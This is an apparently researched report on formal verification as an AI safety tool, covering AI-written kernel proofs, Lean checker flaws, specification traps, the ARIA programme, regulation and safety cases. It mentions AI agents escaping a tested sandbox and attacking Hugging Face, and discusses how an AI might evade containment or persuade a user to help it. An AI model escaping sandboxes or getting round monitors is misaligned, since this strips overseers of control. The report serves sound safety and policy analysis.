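
In the most impressive result so far, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*) used Anthropic's Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that students use. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code. The work took 102 days, including building the verification framework. The researchers didn't need to read the proofs, because a program checked them, but they wrote about three times as much text in prompts as in their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed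 it.

Their theorem covers the exact bytes that the computer loads, several processor cores running at once, and power failures at any moment. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a listed set of errors. But the theorem would also be true of a system that never printed anything, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it prints output. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, so a data centre that rented computing to rival companies would want a separate proof that this can't happen.

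AI systems can also prove hard theorems. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The catalogue of Lean proofs lists its review status as unchecked, and OpenAI cautions that some results without Lean proofs could have problems.

Kang and Kim compare these manuscripts with the Hugging Face breach three months earlier. In both cases an AI proposed candidates and a computer tested them. One valid proof establishes a theorem, and one working exploit shows that a system is unsafe. But failed exploits can't show that a system is safe, however many there are, because safety is a claim about every possible attack. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped from, but the agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities.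 Only a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, and it covers only those that fall within its assumptions.

### Neural networks

None of these proofs covers the inside of an AI model. A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers it learned in training and passes the results through simple functions, many times. No line of code corresponds to "refuse dangerous requests", so verification tools treat the network as one large formula and calculate limits on its output.

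Suppose a network has one input *x*, between 0 and 1, and two neurons. One computes max(0, *x*), the other computes max(0, 1 − *x*), and the output is their sum, which is always 1. A developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron separately. Each can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the method shows only that the sum is between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove the 1.5 limit.

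The tool can calculate a tighter limit by splitting the input range in half. If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron is between 0 and 0.5 and the second is between 0.5 and 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same limit, which completes the proof. Proving a limit of 1.1 this way requires ten pieces. It might require a hundred pieces with two inputs, and 10⁷⁸⁴ with the 784 pixels of a small image. Real tools calculate much tighter limits and split more efficiently, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

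Researchers use verification tools to prove that an image classifier won't change its answer if every pixel changes by a tiny amount, or that a controller's output stays within a given range. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks have 300 hidden neurons each. Researchers have proved, for instance, limits on the score these networks give one advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Newer tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for small changes to one image at a time, but GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters.

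Faster tools would narrow that gap in size, but developers would still need a specification. "Each pixel changes by at most 1 per cent" can be written in terms of the numbers that enter the network, but nobody knows how to write "the user is trying to make a weapon" that way.

For a network that controls a physical process, developers can sometimes prove a useful property without analysing every possible sequence of events. *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, recommends *neural certificates* for this. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence guarantees the property, and it is much easier to check than to find.

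Suppose a controller cools a server hall, and *d* is the difference between the actual temperature and the target. If the controller at least halves *d* every minute, then *d*² falls to a quarter of its value or less each minute. The function *d*² is called the certificate, and anyone who confirms that it shrinks this fast from every allowed starting temperature has proved that the temperature settles at the target. For a complicated system, an AI could search for a suitable function and a checker could confirm it. The guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the equations for how the hall heats up.

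### Actions of AI agents

The agent designs by Ciliberto and colleagues and by Gabbay avoid the problem of the model's internals by checking its actions. Rules about amounts, recipients and files are easy to formalise. To show that an email complies with "write only to addresses on this list", the agent only has to show that the address is on the list. A rule about totals needs a record of earlier actions, like the scheduler's `used`. Otherwise, an agent could get round a €100 limit by making 50 payments of €90. No current design can prove that an email's text won't manipulate its reader.

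Engineers have also begun to build proof checks into the software that agents run on. Linux allows applications to load small programs into its kernel after an automatic safety check, much as Necula and Lee's system did for packet filters. This check rejects some safe programs because its analysis cannot establish that they are safe. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker that would accept a proof supplied with the program in such cases. Machine-checked proofs establish that the checker is sound and that the time and memory it uses are limited.

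The xv6 theorem shows what a proof can offer when an agent remains a black box. A user can run any unverified program in xv6's sandbox, and the theorem guarantees that the kernel stays intact. It does not cover what appears on the screen from then until the next restart. A sandbox like this could stop an agent from taking over the computer, but not from persuading someone at the keyboard to do it for the agent.

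### A British test of the agenda

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme to develop these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, known as davidad, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework.

In the original thesis of early 2024, the programme's technical aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its political aim was to use that success to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's proposals before anyone uses them. One strand would build the mathematical tools, another would train specialised AI to use them, and a third would apply both to physical systems.

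In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the skills that ARIA had planned to pay for, and that it was more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. The programme moved £18 million from this strand to the tools.

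ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat service, but it concluded from AI's progress that high-risk AI would become openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director.

In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann acknowledges that international consensus on gatekeepers is now less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to strengthen society against AI-related threats, with free tools that let large groups of AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems. In a funding call that closed in July, it sought teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and others to attack such systems. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy,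 transport and medical devices before the programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA's redirection is little evidence of whether strong guarantees for physical systems are possible, because ARIA stopped funding new attempts before anyone could find out. It is better evidence about the programme's other assumptions. AI became good at writing proofs sooner than the programme's founder expected, which helps the agenda. But companies also released powerful AI without a gatekeeper sooner than he expected, which no mathematical result could have prevented.

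### From a computing cap to "no serious harm"

The scheduler's specification, `used ≤ cap`, compares two numbers that the program stores. A regulator might also want proof that the data centre's yearly risk of causing serious harm is below one in a million. The program stores no measure of harm, so the developer would have to define harm, then supply a world model that connects each computing job to its effects on people.

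Serious harm is hard to define even in a simple case. The regulator might count a job as seriously harmful if it causes more than ten deaths within a year. Deciding whether a job caused deaths requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and Ammann's thesis suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. But a data centre that refused to run an emergency job for a hospital would then comply, because refusing counts as doing nothing. The definition would also permit a job that killed nine people or wrecked a country's banking system. The regulator could add clauses for these cases, but each would need its own definitions and part of the world model.

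Now suppose that one job designs a protein. The developer's world model describes the result as a file on a disk and contains no laboratories. Nothing in the model can kill anyone, so it is easy to prove that no job causes more than ten deaths. The proof checker correctly accepts the proof. The customer then emails the file to a laboratory that makes the protein, which turns out to be a toxin.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers modelled games mathematically, proved statements about the models, and planted errors to see which ones their checks would catch. The Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs and found all three reversed inequalities. However, it found none of the errors in the rules of the modelled game and did not detect when a theorem was about the wrong goal.

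A researcher can correct a model of a game by playing the game. Processor designers can check their models in a similar way, but they still make mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich based their proof on the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and had to fix a bug in that model. If specialists make errors when they model a machine that people designed from scratch, we should expect errors in models of disease or politics.

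### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules connecting those symbols to the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification protected the mission from some software bugs, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash either, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

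The critics think biology is much harder still. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need data about the body. A 2024 map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Advocates reply that they don't need to simulate anyone. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower claim than that it cannot harm people. Suppose the machine compares every stretch of 50 letters in an order with a list of known pathogens, and refuses the order if any of them matches. This specification concerns only strings of letters, so a developer could prove today that the machine meets it. The check would be a valuable safeguard,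 but it wouldn't stop someone from making a new pathogen, or from ordering 40 letters at a time and joining the pieces.

A world model can also be useful without being accurate, provided its errors are all on the safe side. To prove that a server hall never overheats, an engineer can assume that every chip always draws its maximum power. The real hall will be cooler than the model, but the guarantee still holds. Ammann's programme wants to extend this approach to cases where even the probabilities are uncertain. Instead of choosing one model, the developer would prove that the risk stays below the limit in every model in a wide set:

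> for every model *M* in the set, the probability of harm according to *M* is at most the limit.

The guarantee holds if any model in the set is accurate, so a wider set is safer. But a wider set also includes more alarming models, and the proof has to cover the worst of them. An engineer can use physics to work out how bad things can get in the server hall. For an unfamiliar protein, a cautious set would have to include a model in which it is deadly. No proof of safety would then exist, so this technique would protect people only by forbidding nearly everything.

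Omohundro hopes that AI will translate textbooks and manuals into formal language, which would help where the knowledge already exists. It won't help much with the effects of a new virus, because no textbook describes them. Somebody has to do the experiments, and those take time even if an AI plans them.

Another objection is that proofs only move the difficulty of making AI safe into the world model. Instead of trusting a neural network, people have to trust a description of the world, which may be just as large and as hard to understand, especially if an AI wrote it. Kang and Kim argue similarly that even a proof that software has no exploits moves the remaining risk elsewhere.

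Ammann largely agrees about where the remaining difficulty lies, writing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She sees this as progress because those are the parts that people most need to understand. The programme is developing tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples in them. It also plans monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and raise an alarm if they diverge. A monitor works well for a server hall that warms up slowly, but would be of little use if the first sign of an error were an epidemic.

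So the disagreement is largely about whether the assumptions are easier to check than the system itself. For the computing cap they clearly are, since an auditor can compare the counter with the electricity bill. For "no serious harm", the critics have the stronger argument. The critics' examples don't refute the narrower proposals, but many of the six gates that Tegmark and Omohundro describe require broader claims like "no serious harm".

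### What Gödel's theorem promises

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue for refusing any system without a safety proof. By the theorem, if no proof that a system is safe exists from the axioms that describe it, then there is at least one mathematical structure in which the axioms are true and the statement that the system is safe is false. They treat that structure as a possible attack.

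But the attack may be one that nobody could carry out. Gödel's more famous *incompleteness* theorem shows that no consistent, checkable list of axioms for ordinary arithmetic can prove every true statement about the natural numbers. By the completeness theorem, each true statement left unproved is false in some structure that satisfies the axioms, and that structure contains extra "numbers" larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. Suppose *S*, "the program never breaks the rule at any step", is one of these true but unprovable statements. Then the program in that structure breaks the rule only at a step numbered by one of the extra numbers, which no real computer ever reaches.

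Checking every state of a real computer would avoid this problem, but two 64-bit counters alone have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of values. Checking a billion of them per second would take about 10²² years. A clever proof might be much shorter, but the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

No formula can calculate, for every statement, how long a proof the developer should be prepared to search for. If one could, a program could determine whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length, which Turing's work rules out. In a related result, Kang and Kim prove that an AI that stops searching after a computable number of attempts will miss proofs of infinitely many provable statements, however good it is at suggesting proofs. A better AI will still find more of the proofs that people care about.

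A proof also doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. Gödel's completeness theorem applies only to structures that satisfy the axioms, and the real world may not satisfy them. Suppose one axiom for the data centre is "every job goes through the scheduler". If a technician starts a job by hand, that axiom is false there, and the data centre can exceed the cap even though the proof is valid. A regulator may still refuse systems without proofs, but it would have to do so out of caution, because Gödel's theorem gives no reason to.

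### Proofs of the wrong statement

A specification can also be so weak that anything satisfies it. Suppose a regulator asks for proof that the remaining allowance in the data centre never falls below zero. A developer could submit this in Lean:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (cap used : Nat) : 0 ≤ cap - used :=
  Nat.zero_le (cap - used)
```

Lean accepts the proof, but it is worthless. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 100 − 110 is 0, and the theorem is true however much computing the data centre uses. The theorem also doesn't mention the scheduler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists subtraction among common traps, along with division by zero, which returns zero in Lean, and describes automatic tools that search for such traps.

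A theorem can be equally empty if its premises can never be true. "If a request is less than 0, the total stays within the cap" is true of any scheduler, because no natural number is less than 0. Lean's proof checker doesn't reject such theorems, because their proofs are valid. In *Algebraic World Model*, a separate audit flagged all six theorems of this kind.

These mistakes are common. Bursuc and colleagues examined a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original. Ye and colleagues let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They acknowledge that this method cannot show whether a specification is complete or has the intended meaning.

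AI reviewers miss such errors too. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalise part of statistics, in which three false statements survived several rounds of AI review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposing larger changes to the proof, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

Those researchers wanted their specifications to be right, but a company under a proof mandate would save money if its specification was weak. A capable AI might also find weaknesses that the regulator had missed. The regulator should therefore write the specification, or at least approve it before the company starts work. The regulator could also test the specification on programs that are obviously bad. If a scheduler that accepts every request meets the specification, the specification is wrong.

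### Faulty checkers

A proof checker can accept an invalid proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) distinguishes this from a proof that rests on false assumptions. A *soundness bug* lets someone prove a contradiction without assuming one, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

People found several flaws in Lean in the summer of 2026, often with AI, including the kernel flaw behind the false Collatz proof. Less than a week before fixing that flaw, the developers fixed another that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The flaw Hulin found didn't affect the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources. In September the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean appeared to accept. The company's *A “proof”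 of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the fault to a function outside the kernel that cuts up strings of text.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them. One involved the kernel's record of expressions it had already found equal. If it had matched *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it treated *a* and *c* as equal without comparing them. That inference doesn't always agree with the kernel's direct comparison, so an attacker could affect the answer by choosing which expressions the kernel compared first.

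Another exploited a 32-bit counter that wrapped round to zero, the same kind of error that breaks the scheduler at 2⁶⁴. The third also worked against the independent checker nanoda, so running both checkers would not have caught it.

All three attacks required a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check others' proofs, as a regulator would. A regulator would have to keep every proof it had accepted and recheck them all whenever somebody fixed a checker. It would also need a rule for systems whose proofs no longer passed.

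Verifying the checkers themselves should reduce the number of such errors. *Keel* found bugs in an earlier checker written in C while proving its own checker correct. AI helped write the proofs and Lean checked them, so the result still depends partly on Lean being sound. Faulty checkers are probably the least serious of the problems here. Anyone can demonstrate a soundness bug by proving a contradiction, and developers can usually fix it within days, whereas a world model that leaves out a laboratory produces no contradiction to reveal the mistake.

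### What a regulator could ask for now

The following claims run from those that a regulator could reasonably ask developers to prove today to those that nobody can.

1. *A small program enforces an exact rule, such as a computing cap or a list of authorised users.* AI can already write many such programs together with their proofs. The regulator would have to check separately that the program is running and that its inputs are accurate.
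2. *The proof checker is sound and finishes within a set time.* *Keel* shows that this is possible for a specialised checker. Any company or agency that relies on a checker to control access to powerful hardware should have to meet this standard.
3. *An agent's payment, message or file access stays within formal limits.* The proofs are simple, but nobody has shown that agents can produce them quickly enough in everyday use. A regulator could begin with rare, high-value actions, where a delay does little damage.
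4. *A sandbox prevents an unverified program from corrupting the system around it.* Two experts needed 102 days for a small operating system, so developers would need notice and probably a simpler design. A regulator should ask for a separate proof about data leaks.
5. *A small neural network keeps its output within limits for a stated range of inputs.* This is reasonable for a controller with a few hundred neurons. The regulator also needs evidence that real inputs stay within that range.
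6. *All the software in a large AI data centre is correct.* This is too much to ask at present. A regulator could instead require proofs for the parts that control access, record usage and isolate customers from one another.
7. *A frontier model will not deceive its users, help to make a weapon or cause serious harm.* Nobody can prove this, or even state it precisely enough to try. A regulator should ask for tests, audits and a safety case, and should treat any company that offers a proof with suspicion.

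## Do regulators already accept or require formal proofs?

Regulators accept formal proofs for some small, well-understood pieces of software, and occasionally require them. Aviation authorities let a proof replace certain tests, Europe's railway standard has long favoured proofs, and one security certification requires them at its highest level. People still review the specification and test the finished product. None of the main AI laws signed by late 2026 requires a formal proof or gives a developer credit for one.

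### Aircraft

Regulators in America and Europe accept compliance with the standard DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. Its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B, set 66 objectives for the most critical software, many of which explicitly referred to tests. A company that preferred to use a proof had to convince the authority to accept it, according to the slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). DO-178C came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Proof is still optional, but NASA's *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* explains that applicants can now earn certification credit for formal methods without first justifying them as an alternative.

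The industry wanted this partly because testing is expensive. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. It also describes how Airbus replaced some of its unit tests, which run each function separately on chosen inputs, with proofs. An engineer writes a contract for each function, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs, and then writes the function in C. A tool then tries to prove that the function meets its contract. Airbus has used this method for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. It took less effort than unit testing overall, mainly because later changes to the software were easier to verify.

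Testers of aircraft software also have to measure how much of the code their tests have run. Code that no test reaches may reveal a gap in the tests, a missing requirement, or code that shouldn't be there. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four checks. For the data-centre scheduler, they would work like this:

1. *Every requirement has a proof, and somebody has justified every assumption.* One assumption is that `used + request` stays below 2⁶⁴.
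2. *The requirements cover every input and every output.* The specification `used ≤ cap` fails this check, because a scheduler that refused every job would satisfy it. A complete contract would say that if `used + request ≤ cap`, the job runs and `used` rises by `request`, and that otherwise the job doesn't run and `used` stays the same.
3. *Each output depends only on the inputs it should.* The customer's name must not affect whether a job runs.
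4. *No code lacks a requirement.* Reviewers have to look for such code themselves, because no practical formal tool can find all of it.

The second check is a good defence against weak specifications. For this check, a tool can confirm that the cases cover all inputs and don't overlap, but people also review the contracts. Moy and Ledinot caution that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement.

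Airbus still runs many tests. It writes its higher-level requirements in ordinary language, so it tests the integrated software against them, including the software's timing and behaviour on the real hardware. It also analyses the compiled code, because the proof covers only the C source.

Dassault engineers experimented with proving that a few hundred internal conditions in the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets hold even when the inputs are abnormal. People had previously argued for these conditions by hand because testing them was expensive and inconclusive. Dassault still tests the software with pilots and real equipment.

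The regulator doesn't need to run a proof checker. Under DO-178C, the applicant submits a plan, a list of the exact software versions and a summary of how it met the objectives, and officials can inspect the proofs and reviews behind them. In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, by contrast, hardware would check the proof and no official would read the application. Officials and applicants needed help with the new method, so in 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples for both, according to NASA Langley's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

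Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no fatal accident since 1992 had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. The aviation industry achieved this excellent record almost entirely with tests and reviews. But the record doesn't show whether the requirements were right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic system responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified, so a valid proof that it met them would not have prevented the crashes.

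### Railways

European railway regulation has gone further than DO-333. For software at the two highest safety levels, the standard EN 50128 listed formal proof as "highly recommended", so a developer who chose another technique had to justify it.

The best-known example is line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport wrote its safety-critical software with the *B method*. Engineers begin with an abstract specification and refine it in stages until it is simple enough to translate into code. At each stage they prove that the new version satisfies the previous one. For the data centre, the abstract version might keep a list of all accepted jobs, and a refined version might keep only the running total, `used`. The proof would show that `used` always equals the sum of the jobs on the list.

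Matra's engineers proved about 27,800 statements covering software that came to 86,000 lines of Ada code. They dropped unit tests for this software but still tested the system on simulators and on the track. They reported that those tests found no bugs in the proved part. People had to check the abstract specification against the requirements, which were written in ordinary language, because no proof could connect the two. The processors also encoded their data so that a hardware fault would produce an invalid code and stop the train.

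A stopped train is usually safe, so a railway's specification can require trains to stop whenever safety is in doubt. Stopping is also usually safe for an AI training run, but not for an AI system that a hospital depends on.

### Security certificates

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. At the highest, EAL7, the developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the product's functions and a formal high-level design, and prove that the three correspond. The developer doesn't have to prove anything about the code, and can use less formal arguments to connect the design to the code. An independent laboratory examines this evidence, reruns all the developer's tests and tries to break into the product. A government-backed body then issues the certificate.

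Proof is therefore compulsory at EAL7. No general rule requires anyone to seek EAL7, though a buyer can insist on it. The very few products that have reached it include data diodes, which let information pass between two networks in only one direction. A data diode's function can be described in one sentence, which makes it unusually well suited to formal specification.

The certificate covers only what the developer describes in the *security target*, a document that sets out the product's security claims and conditions of use. The laboratory checks that this document is coherent, and a buyer can demand that it match a standard profile. A buyer who sees only the "EAL7" label doesn't know which attacks the developer chose to consider. An AI company could similarly advertise a model as "proven safe" when the theorem covers only a peripheral part of the product, such as its login page.

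### A kernel and a helicopter

Researchers have gone further than EAL7 requires. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that the C code of seL4, a very small operating-system kernel, behaves as its specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries. The work also uncovered 144 bugs that testing had missed.

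The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine were correct. Later work removed the need to assume the compiler was correct for some processors. It also proved that the kernel stops programs from reading or altering one another's data without permission, but did not rule out programs inferring secrets from timing.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of xv6 took two people 102 days with an AI's help, or roughly half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for the earlier proof. The two projects proved different theorems about different kernels, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Much of the old case against requiring proofs rested on the labor they took.

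DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested how well a verified kernel resists attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers installed the seL4 kernel on an onboard computer and moved existing software, most of it unverified, into separate compartments. Professional attackers had easily taken over the original system. They then had six weeks to attack the new one, starting with control of one compartment, but failed to reach the flight controls.

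Six weeks of failed attacks are evidence that engineers can gain real protection by putting a verified core under a lot of unverified software, but they don't prove that the helicopter was secure. An AI model would be another unverified program in a compartment.

### What current AI laws ask for

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine American, European and voluntary schemes for regulating frontier AI up to June 2026. Four duties recur throughout: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses its models' risks and takes measures to reduce them. The table below covers the main laws in force or signed by late 2026, including two California laws from September.

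| Law | What counts as evidence | Who examines it | Where a formal proof could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Model evaluations, risk assessments, documentation, incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | In the documentation, alongside the required tests |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, transparency reports, incident reports | The state and the public; outside evaluators are optional | In the framework |
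| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework and incident reports, due within 72 hours | The state and the public; outside evaluators are optional | In the framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A published framework, transparency reports, incident reports, a yearly audit | An independent auditor and the state | In the framework, for the auditor to check |
| California's SB 813 | Assessments by state-designated verifiers, which are voluntary | The verifier | In the verifier's methods |
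| California's AB 1405 | Audit reports in a prescribed form | A registered auditor | In the evidence for an audit |

Developers could submit a formal proof under any of these laws without an amendment, but none of the laws requires officials to do anything with it. They contain no formal specification that a system could be proved to meet, and they name no proof checker. The authorities mostly receive prose. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

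The European rules leave the most room for unusual evidence. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company that doesn't follow the code of practice or a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and a proof could be part of that. But Article 55 also requires the company to evaluate its model, including with adversarial tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers can replace some of their tests with proofs, but an AI company could only use a proof to supplement these tests. This is sensible because nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will behave safely.

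A formal proof could gain some legal force through a company's own framework. If a developer promised in its framework to check a proof before every update to the program that controls access to its model, an independent auditor in Illinois would have to confirm each year that it had done so. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the duty to hire an auditor applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones. However, developers write these frameworks and revise them every year, so a company could probably drop an inconvenient promise at the next revision.

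California's SB 813 might produce the first AI auditors who specialise in proofs. By 2028 a state agency must create a process for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risk. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies, which could include a proof checker. Nobody has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

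AB 1405 regulates auditors from 2029 and requires them to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A standard for proofs about AI infrastructure, similar to DO-333, would therefore affect Californian audits without any new law.

Two other provisions of AB 1405 would suit formal proofs well. An audit report must describe matters within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence, so an auditor could list a proof's assumptions there. Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, so a firm that wrote a company's specification couldn't then certify it as adequate.

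American federal policy is even weaker. In 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of an executive order under which models would reach the public "after they've been proven safe", though he almost certainly didn't mean formal proof. CSIS reports that the order, issued in June, only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release.

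### Safety cases

The AI laws require developers to describe what they do about risk, but not to make a complete argument that the risk is low enough. A safety case is meant to provide that argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

Other industries have long experience with safety cases. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Britain then required the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case to the regulator and have it accepted before operating. The operator has to identify the hazards of its own platform, whereas before it could satisfy inspectors by following detailed rules.

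The best-known warning about safety cases comes from the same country. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A public inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire, because the people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe and treated the document as paperwork. A proof checker applies its rules mechanically, whatever people assume, but the people who write its specifications could still be complacent in this way.

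OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The documentation would not have to amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also exclude deployment.

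A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review the documentation. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a new problem, such as a security flaw, that might invalidate the case.

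The dissenting report directly addresses what went wrong with the Nimrod, and regulators should copy it. But everyone in this process who can stop a run works for OpenAI, whereas a British oil company needs an outside regulator to accept its safety case.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required safety reviews before a model moved from research to internal use and before its public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A later proposal from its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, would require all companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed capability threshold. The proposal did not specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

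### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aircraft, train and kernel developers had to produce the evidence themselves, and advocates of a proof mandate would put the same burden on AI developers. But the certified products had narrow functions. A train controller keeps trains apart, and engineers can list its inputs and specify the correct response to each. A frontier model accepts any text and may write a poem or attack a server. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties every safety case to "a given context", but a general-purpose model is used in millions of contexts.

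Certified software also has a stable specification. Aircraft makers can spend years on one version of a flight-control program because airlines will use it for decades. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the new models often have abilities that nobody specified or predicted.

Another reason DO-178C would exclude a frontier model is that developers have to trace all their code to requirements and remove any code that has no purpose. Nobody can say which requirement each of a neural network's billions of learned numbers serves.

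Aviation software is designed mainly to withstand accidents, such as a broken sensor or a pilot's mistake. An AI mandate also has to account for a capable system that may search for gaps in its own containment. The Common Criteria and HACMS are better precedents than aviation because their evaluators act as attackers.

### A narrower mandate

These differences apply much less to the ordinary software around the model. A sandbox, an access-control program and a usage meter have narrow functions, and their specifications can stay the same when a company trains a new model. A regulator could require proofs for components like these and a safety case for the whole system.

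OpenAI's guidelines contain a rule that would be a good candidate. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the training run must pause automatically. With a limit of ten minutes, and one more minute for the machines to stop, the specification might be:

> For every alert raised at time *t*, either a named person acknowledges it by *t* + 10 minutes or the run has stopped by *t* + 11 minutes.

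A developer could prove that a small control program meets this specification, assuming that the clock is accurate and the machines obey a stop command. Engineers would test those assumptions by disconnecting the clock and raising alerts during real runs. The safety case would also need evidence that the monitor detects dangerous behaviour and that the person on duty reads an alert before acknowledging it.

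The same division of labour would work for other components:

- *The sandbox.* The proof would show that a program inside it can't reach the network or alter the host computer. Attack teams would still test the hardware and everything else the proof assumes.
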